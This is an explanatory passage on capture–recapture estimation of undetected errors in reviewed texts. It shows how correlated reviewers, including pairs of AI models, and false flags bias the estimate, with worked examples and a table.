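Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this version to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it for proofreaders in 1975. Ecologists use the same calculation to count animals by catching, marking, releasing and recapturing them, which gives the method its name.

If two reviewers each find 30 errors and 15 are the same, the estimated total, N, is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. Together they have found 45 different errors, so an estimated 15 remain unseen. A common refinement, Chapman's formula, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 59 here and still works when the reviewers have no errors in common. The usual 95% confidence interval around that estimate is about 45 to 73.

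Suppose the text also contains 40 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, perhaps because both learned the same mistaken theory. a, b and m do not change, so the estimate is still 60. The true total is 100, far outside the margin, and 55 errors remain instead of 15.

A small chance of recognising these errors makes little difference. The next table shows the effect of changing the chance that a reviewer finds each of these 40 errors, assuming that each reviewer finds half of the 60 ordinary ones.

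| Chance of finding each hard error | Errors found by each reviewer | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 15 | 60 | 100 |
| 5% | 32 | 15.1 | 68 | 100 |
| 25% | 40 | 17.5 | 91 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 100 | 100 |

The estimate is too low whenever the reviewers tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all errors that they find, and ρ is the correlation between their finds, the formula gives on average about

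N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))).

Even with 40 of the 100 errors invisible, the correlation is only about 0.29, and each reviewer finds 30% of the total. A correlation of that size does not look alarming, and it is close to those that researchers have measured between different language models' mistakes.

False flags, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in ecology. When researchers identify animals from genetic samples, a laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that never appears in another sample, so the population looks larger than it is. If each reviewer above also reports ten different false errors, a and b rise to 40 while m stays at 15, and the estimate becomes 107. That is close to the true total of 100 only because two unrelated mistakes nearly cancel. Evaluators should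 therefore confirm that each flag marks a real error before they count it.

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. In the first study, Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions, but they could not check the accuracy of their estimates because they did not know the true number of defects in any session. Evaluators of an answer key usually won't know the true number of errors either.

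Choosing dissimilar reviewers can reduce the bias. Two copies of one model are the worst pair, and two different models may not be much better. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. If every reviewer finds the same number of errors, seven times as much overlap makes the estimated total one seventh as large. Part of the difference in overlap may arise because human reviewers choose to comment on different aspects of a paper, so their low overlap doesn't prove that they miss errors independently. Still, a person and a model, or two specialists from rival schools of thought, should make a better pair than two models.

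Pairing reviewers who use different kinds of evidence is better still. For example, one might look for contradictions in the text while the other checks original records. For the formula to work, only one of them has to be equally likely to find every error. A third reviewer who could find half of all 100 errors, regardless of type, would find 50, including 15 of the first reviewer's 30, and the formula would give 30 × 50 / 15 = 100. Taking new measurements for a random sample of claims comes closest to meeting this condition, because random sampling does not favour claims that look doubtful.

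But no choice of reviewers removes the bias completely, because there can also be errors that none of the reviewers or tests can recognise. These errors add nothing to a, b or m, so a text with 60 recognisable errors produces the same counts as a text with those 60 plus 40 unrecognisable ones. More reviewers or a better formula would not reveal the difference. Evaluators who publish an estimate of 60 should describe it as an estimate of the errors that reviewers like theirs can recognise.
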